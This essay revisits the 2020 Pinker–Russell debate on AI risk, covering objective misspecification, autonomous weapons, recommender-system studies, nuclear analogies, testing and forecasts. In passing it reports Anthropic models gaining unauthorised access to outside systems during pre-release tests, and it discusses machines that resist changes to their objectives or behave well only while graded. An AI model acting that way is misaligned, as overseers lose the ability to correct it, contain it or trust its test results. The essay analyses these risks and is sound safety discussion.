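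The theorem assumes that the machine never stops optimising and that its objective never changes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore cites it among studies of limiting how hard a machine optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offered two remedies. In the first, the machine holds constant every feature the objective omits, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what those features are. In the second, people keep revising the objective so that it always includes what they care about most at the time. They proved that revision leads to steady improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

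Revising a design as problems appear is ordinary engineering, so this second result partly supports Pinker. But revising works only if the machine doesn't prevent people from changing its objective, which is the problem the off-switch game addresses.

Russell made his point about ranking futures three times, but Pinker kept returning to stories about machines with one goal. Russell finally suggested that if Pinker thought the right objective was easy to write down, he should put it in his next paper and let Bostrom and others look for ways it could fail. Pinker didn't take up the suggestion. Russell had the stronger argument on the mathematics. Pinker's remaining defence was that no sensible engineer would give such a machine power, a claim that can't be settled mathematically.

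### The killer gerbils

Pinker also objected to a style of reasoning he associated with people who study existential risk. In this reasoning, extinction would destroy practically infinite future value, so even the tiniest chance of it seems to outweigh every ordinary problem. He said this would justify worrying about anything that isn't logically impossible, including the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils" that nibble everyone to death. Meanwhile, he argued, clever people would neglect climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and Alzheimer's disease.

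Russell asked whether Pinker would dismiss the gerbils if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. This is a good answer because it gives a reason to take AI more seriously than gerbils. Russell didn't defend the arithmetic of infinite harm, and his case doesn't depend on it. If AI had a one in a thousand chance of killing the 7.5 billion people alive in 2020, the expected toll would be 7.5 million deaths, without counting future people. The main disagreement is over whether the chance is anywhere near that large, and neither man estimated it.

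Neither of them said how much effort AI safety was taking from other problems. Pinker warned that "we are misallocating our worry budget". Russell answered that nobody was proposing to stop work on climate change, and that biologists had taken precautions against new diseases when they invented synthetic biology. His example shows that a field can anticipate its own dangers, but not how much effort each problem should get.

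### Tools and weapons

Russell said that AI had to abandon its old framework. Pinker agreed that this might be true of machines that pursue broad goals "by any means", but he preferred tools that solve specific problems. Russell didn't respond to this in the debate, but he had rejected tool AI in the Future of Life Institute's 2019 interview, partly because many tools are already agents.

That answer doesn't address part of Pinker's proposal, which was also about how much power people give a machine. A Go program is an agent, as Russell said, but it is safe because all it can do is place stones on a board. Russell's household robot is a better example because it would have to act in a home full of people and animals. He also had a stronger example in the same interview, social media algorithms, which are narrow tools with enormous reach.

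When Pinker and Russell discussed autonomous weapons, neither pointed out that an armed drone that hunts people is also a narrow tool. Russell described a small drone carrying explosives, made by the Turkish company STM, which he said advertised it as able to track and attack people by recognising their faces. Pinker compared such weapons with ordinary ones and replied that few had asked whether smarter weapons might kill fewer people. He thought the real aim should be to make the use of any weapon less likely.

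Russell saw "some truth in that". He had found it odd that Human Rights Watch, which exists because of the crimes of human soldiers, was campaigning against the weapons that would replace them. His own objection was that autonomous weapons could be used in large numbers without the people other weapons require. There are at least 100 million Kalashnikov rifles in private hands, but each needs a person to carry it, and an army of a million needs another 10 million people to feed, train, move and protect it.

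He also argued that killing with drones would be cheaper than killing with bullets. In the Second World War, armies fired between 1,000 and 10,000 bullets for every person who died. He took 3,000 as typical, which would cost about $1,000 today, and thought a drone would be cheaper even if it succeeded only a quarter of the time. That is true only if each drone costs less than $250. At that success rate, killing a million people would take four million drones, so his remark that one truckload could do it looks exaggerated. The point about supervision doesn't depend on these figures. Pinker didn't answer it and turned to the benefits of AI, such as an end to dangerous work and more help for old people who want to stay at home.

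### How far apart they were

Late in the debate, Russell said he didn't think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and thought people would then probably either restrict further development if they couldn't find a way to prevent disaster, or work out how to make AI provably safe. He compared himself and Pinker to two people who both expect sunny weather but disagree about how to make sure of it.

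Russell's optimism depends on people noticing the danger from AI and working on it, while Pinker thought much of that work was a distraction from real problems. If Russell is right, a low chance of extinction is no reason to stop worrying, because worrying helps keep it low. Pinker could reply that testing and common sense would keep the risk low without any talk of extinction. In his closing remarks, Pinker said that he agreed with most of Russell's assessment, but that the word "existential" didn't help.

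By then Pinker had conceded that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". Russell had granted that intelligence isn't a single scale, that some feared AI scenarios are physically impossible, and that his own proposal left many difficult research problems unsolved.

### What they have said since

By June 2026, Russell sounded more alarmed. In a German news report, *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), he warned of AI's existential dangers and of humanity losing control of the technology. In 2020 he had counted on people to tighten control once they saw warning signs. He may still expect them to act in time, since warning of a danger doesn't mean predicting it will happen.

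Pinker has kept his main doubts. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who used to write Slate Star Codex, challenged him to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined and replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), subtitled "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that live debates are a poor way to find the truth, but called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

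Pinker returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in a long essay that November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Days later he was a guest on Michael Shermer's podcast. Shermer introduced the episode in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026) by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where estimates of the odds of extinction come from. Pinker had raised the first two questions with Russell in 2020, and the third is close to his complaint about tiny probabilities.

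Pinker has also joined a campaign alongside people who fear the outcome he doubts. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. Pinker's name comes first on the list of signatories published with the statement. Tegmark, Hadfield-Menell and Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Russell's centre, also signed, but Russell's name isn't on that list. The statement condemns Anthropic for ignoring its own warning about lost control, so Pinker could sign without accepting that the warning is true.

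## The real cases they cited and how their forecasts fared

Pinker and Russell also cited past harm in social media, energy and computer hardware as evidence. They made predictions about AI that can now be checked against the past six years.

### Did click-maximising feeds change what people want?

Social media was Russell's main case. In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 interview, he said that platforms earned money from clicks and built algorithms to maximise them. He said the algorithms did this by gradually pushing people's preferences towards one extreme or the other until those people became "predictable clickers", instead of by the obvious method of showing people what they like. He cited no study for this.

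In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 debate, Russell used the example of click-through to answer Pinker's view that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful system a bad objective. Russell said that Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had made much the same argument to him on Facebook. When Russell asked him about click-through, LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using it years ago. Russell asked why, and LeCun said, "Oh, because it was the incorrect objective."

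The written exchange that best fits this story is a 2019 Facebook thread about "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, though it went a little differently. LeCun did write that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine with open-ended objectives and no safeguards. But he brought up click-through himself, as an example of a company changing an objective when problems appeared. Russell then called click-through the wrong objective. LeCun found the click-through story "unremarkable", because people correct bad side effects when they see them.

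LeCun gave the case as an example of a repair, but Russell's retelling makes it sound like a confession. The case still counts against Pinker's position, because competent engineers did give a flawed objective to a system that reached billions of people. It also supports LeCun's, because they were able to replace that objective. The exchange isn't evidence that the feeds changed anyone's preferences, which would take experiments to establish.

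Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used 100,000 automated accounts to study YouTube's recommendations. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology as an account followed them, but a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts.

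In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how such recommendations affect viewers. They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a first video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some saw two recommendations from each side of the issue, while others saw three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other side. The slanted lists changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their opinions. The largest significant shift was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, in one group of moderates. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos, some of which grew steadily more extreme, and again there was no substantial effect.

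These results are strong evidence against the idea that an evening on YouTube radicalises people, but weaker evidence against Russell's claim, which described a gradual process. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the slant was fixed in advance, so no algorithm could learn what would change a particular person. Liu and colleagues said they could not rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

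Two experiments on X did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 people install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues compared each change to about three years of the long-term US trend.

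Ranking can therefore change how people feel about each other, but this experiment gives little support to Russell's explanation of why an algorithm would do it. The changes had no significant effect on engagement, and hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. Political posts did attract more than other posts, so a feed that maximises engagement might still spread hostility by showing more politics.

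The longest experiment comes closest to what Russell described. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm raised users' engagement and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues attributed part of this difference to the accounts people followed, since users who had found conservative activists through the algorithm kept following them after it was switched off.

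This may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. Science Media Centre Spain notes that the study was done with Meta and funded by it. The result also fits Russell's complaint that "we can't undo it". But on average the users moved in one direction rather than towards both extremes, and their hostility to the other party did not change.

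A recommender can also learn from people in ways its designers did not intend. In a field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from users' behavior during the campaign, and the users remained more engaged after it ended.

None of these experiments tested whether feeds make people more predictable. That would require measuring how well an algorithm predicts someone's clicks before and after months of use, so "predictable clickers" is still only a plausible guess. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that an algorithm built for engagement can shift opinions somewhat without anyone intending it.

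### Fossil fuels and nuclear power

Russell's second case came from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who suggested thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system. On this view, a corporation is an algorithm that maximises something like quarterly profits, and its employees are parts whose own wishes count for little. Russell said people had warned about the harm a hundred years ago, but the industry had "outwitted" everyone else. He took this as proof that the danger he described already exists.

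Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it, and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

The two explanations overlap, because a company's objective leaves out harms that nobody pays for. Russell mentioned externalities, the economists' word for such harms, but he also argued that the companies resisted correction. In the thread with LeCun, he wrote that oil companies had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and had run a campaign that they lost among academics but won in the real world. Pinker's explanation explains why people burned the fuel better than it explains why governments were so slow to tax it. Voters' preference for cheap energy may be enough to explain the delay, so it's unclear from this case how much the industry's cunning mattered.

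The case is also an imperfect analogy for a machine. LeCun pointed out that societies already use laws to correct the objectives of companies and governments, which he called superhuman entities. He admitted that this sometimes fails, and he thought these failures were a more immediate threat to humanity than AI. Russell replied that pollution is a fairly easy case because governments can measure it and charge for it, but nobody knows how to put a price on changing what people want.

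Nuclear power was the one case both men used, and they agreed that abandoning it had done great harm. Russell, who has a house in France, praised the country's cheap and reliable nuclear electricity. He said the industry had shrunk by a factor of ten or more because of Chernobyl, and that the world had lost the benefits by paying too little attention to the risks. He can only have meant the building of new reactors, since the world's reactors produced more electricity in 2019 than in 1986. Pinker blamed fear, saying that the accident at Three Mile Island killed no one, that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation, and that even Chernobyl killed fewer people than fossil fuels kill every day. The Chernobyl comparison depends heavily on whether one counts later cancers.

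Pinker feared that talk of extinction would lead people to reject AI despite its usefulness. Russell thought an accident would turn people against it far more effectively, and that engineers prevent accidents by describing them in advance. For example, a reactor designer asks what happens if molten sodium in the pipes meets water. He compared staying silent about such failures to the behavior of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

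Both lessons can be true, since an industry can neglect a danger and the public can then overreact to it. Russell's lesson is more useful to developers, who have more control over the first accident than over the public's response. But he weakened it near the end of the debate, when he said that Japan's nuclear industry had failed even though it was sophisticated and cared about safety. If that is right, a good safety culture may not be enough for AI either.

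### Testing before release

Pinker wanted engineers to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell agreed about testing but doubted that it could give much confidence in a machine more capable than people. He said Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. The well-known Pentium fault, from 1994, was in division, but this doesn't affect his argument.

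Russell said that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have found the fault. He thought AI was a much harder case. A specification for division is short and exact, but one for a powerful AI system would have to cover how the machine and the world will develop together, and whether people will like the result. Control engineers can prove such things only for a few simple designs. His objection therefore applies to verification almost as much as to testing.

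In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that some of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during pre-release security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic explained in September that Claude's instructions had described a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's first search of 141,000 test transcripts missed one of the four incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and a search of 481 million found no others. In October, Anthropic reported other unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

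Pinker's advice depends on testing the machine before it can do any damage. That works for a bridge or a chip, but a realistic test of an AI agent that works through a computer requires giving it realistic access, and that access makes it dangerous. Still, the main mistake was an ordinary one about a network connection, and Pinker could fairly say that finding and fixing such mistakes is an engineer's job. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents, with wide access to transcripts and employees.

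A harder problem for Pinker is that a model that has learned to please its grader may behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Running the same test a billion times wouldn't reveal the difference. Russell's chip example did not include this problem, because a Pentium gives the same wrong answer whether or not anyone is checking.

### Deep learning and the wall

Pinker and Russell agreed about deep learning, and both were largely wrong. Russell expected perhaps another decade of useful progress from it, but said the field would "hit a wall" unless it brought back older work on logic, probability and knowledge. Pinker thought it already had hit a wall. He said that if you asked Siri or Google for music players without a camera, you got a list of players with discussions of their cameras.

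Their main argument was that neural networks needed far more examples than people do to learn something. A child can recognise giraffes for life after one crude drawing, while a neural network needed thousands or millions of pictures. Russell thought this was because the child has prior knowledge that the network lacks. He mocked the idea that a machine could learn from billions or trillions of examples how to write an email asking for a job, arguing that the universe doesn't contain enough data to learn such things directly.

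OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), less than three weeks before the episode. The title names the ability that Russell thought was missing. Training on an enormous amount of text had given the model a kind of prior knowledge, so it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Russell had briefly considered this possibility, that a network might build up features over time that make the next concept easier to learn, and saw "probably some truth in that".

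He did better at predicting what machines would be able to do. He predicted that by the end of the 2020s they would understand language, at least in a simplified sense, and that they would take over much of the work in call centres. He expected this to come from combining deep learning with symbolic and probabilistic methods, but most of the progress came from large neural networks. Symbolic methods have returned in a different role, as many of the mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 come with versions in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

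Russell also said that he would "just smile" when people claimed that scaling up deep learning by another three orders of magnitude would make it more intelligent than humans. The GPT-3 paper reports that training the model took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so a thousandfold increase would be 3.1 × 10²⁶. Developers have since used far more computing power than GPT-3 needed, and AI has come much closer to human ability than his remark implied.

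But developers improved the algorithms as well as building models bigger than GPT-3. For example, they used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem step by step. Russell may therefore have been right that making the systems of 2020 bigger would not be enough. He was wrong about where the improvement would come from, because researchers mostly found better ways to do deep learning instead of returning to the methods it had displaced. The effects of scale and of better algorithms are hard to separate, since researchers need a lot of computing power to find out which algorithms work.

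Pinker's prediction about cancer has fared worse. He said that a system able to cure it would first need training on "60 million other diseases and their cures". He assumed that a machine learns to solve a problem only from many solved problems of the same kind. AI has solved some open problems in mathematics, even though those don't come with millions of solved copies either.

Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof, whereas a cancer drug proposed by a machine still has to go through trials in patients. Pinker had made this point, arguing that a machine can't learn about the physical world faster than experiments allow.

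### How soon

In 2020 Russell said that most experts expected something like superintelligence around the middle of the century. Researchers in China tended to say 20 years, and those in the United States and Europe about 40. He thought this too optimistic, and was "reasonably confident" only that it would happen by the end of the century, after several major breakthroughs.

Some prominent forecasts are decades shorter than Russell's figures. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has for years given about even odds of human-level AI, a lower bar than superintelligence, by 2028. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI far surpassing people by about the end of 2027. Russell's figures were meant to summarise surveys of the whole field, whereas these forecasts come from one person and one group, and Legg helps to run a company that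 is trying to build such systems.

Russell's forecast can't be proved wrong before 2100, and superintelligence in 2028 would fulfil it. His belief that the average expert was too optimistic now looks doubtful. He said that his worry didn't depend on superintelligence being close, so an earlier date doesn't undermine his argument. But it does make his reassurance less convincing, because he was counting on early warnings and enough time to act on them.

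Pinker gave no date. He said that even the best forecasters studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock do about as well as chance after five years, and that nobody could predict whether AI would take over testing scientific hypotheses. That caution also applies to the shorter forecasts and to his own prediction, later in the same conversation, that superintelligence was "unlikely to exist".
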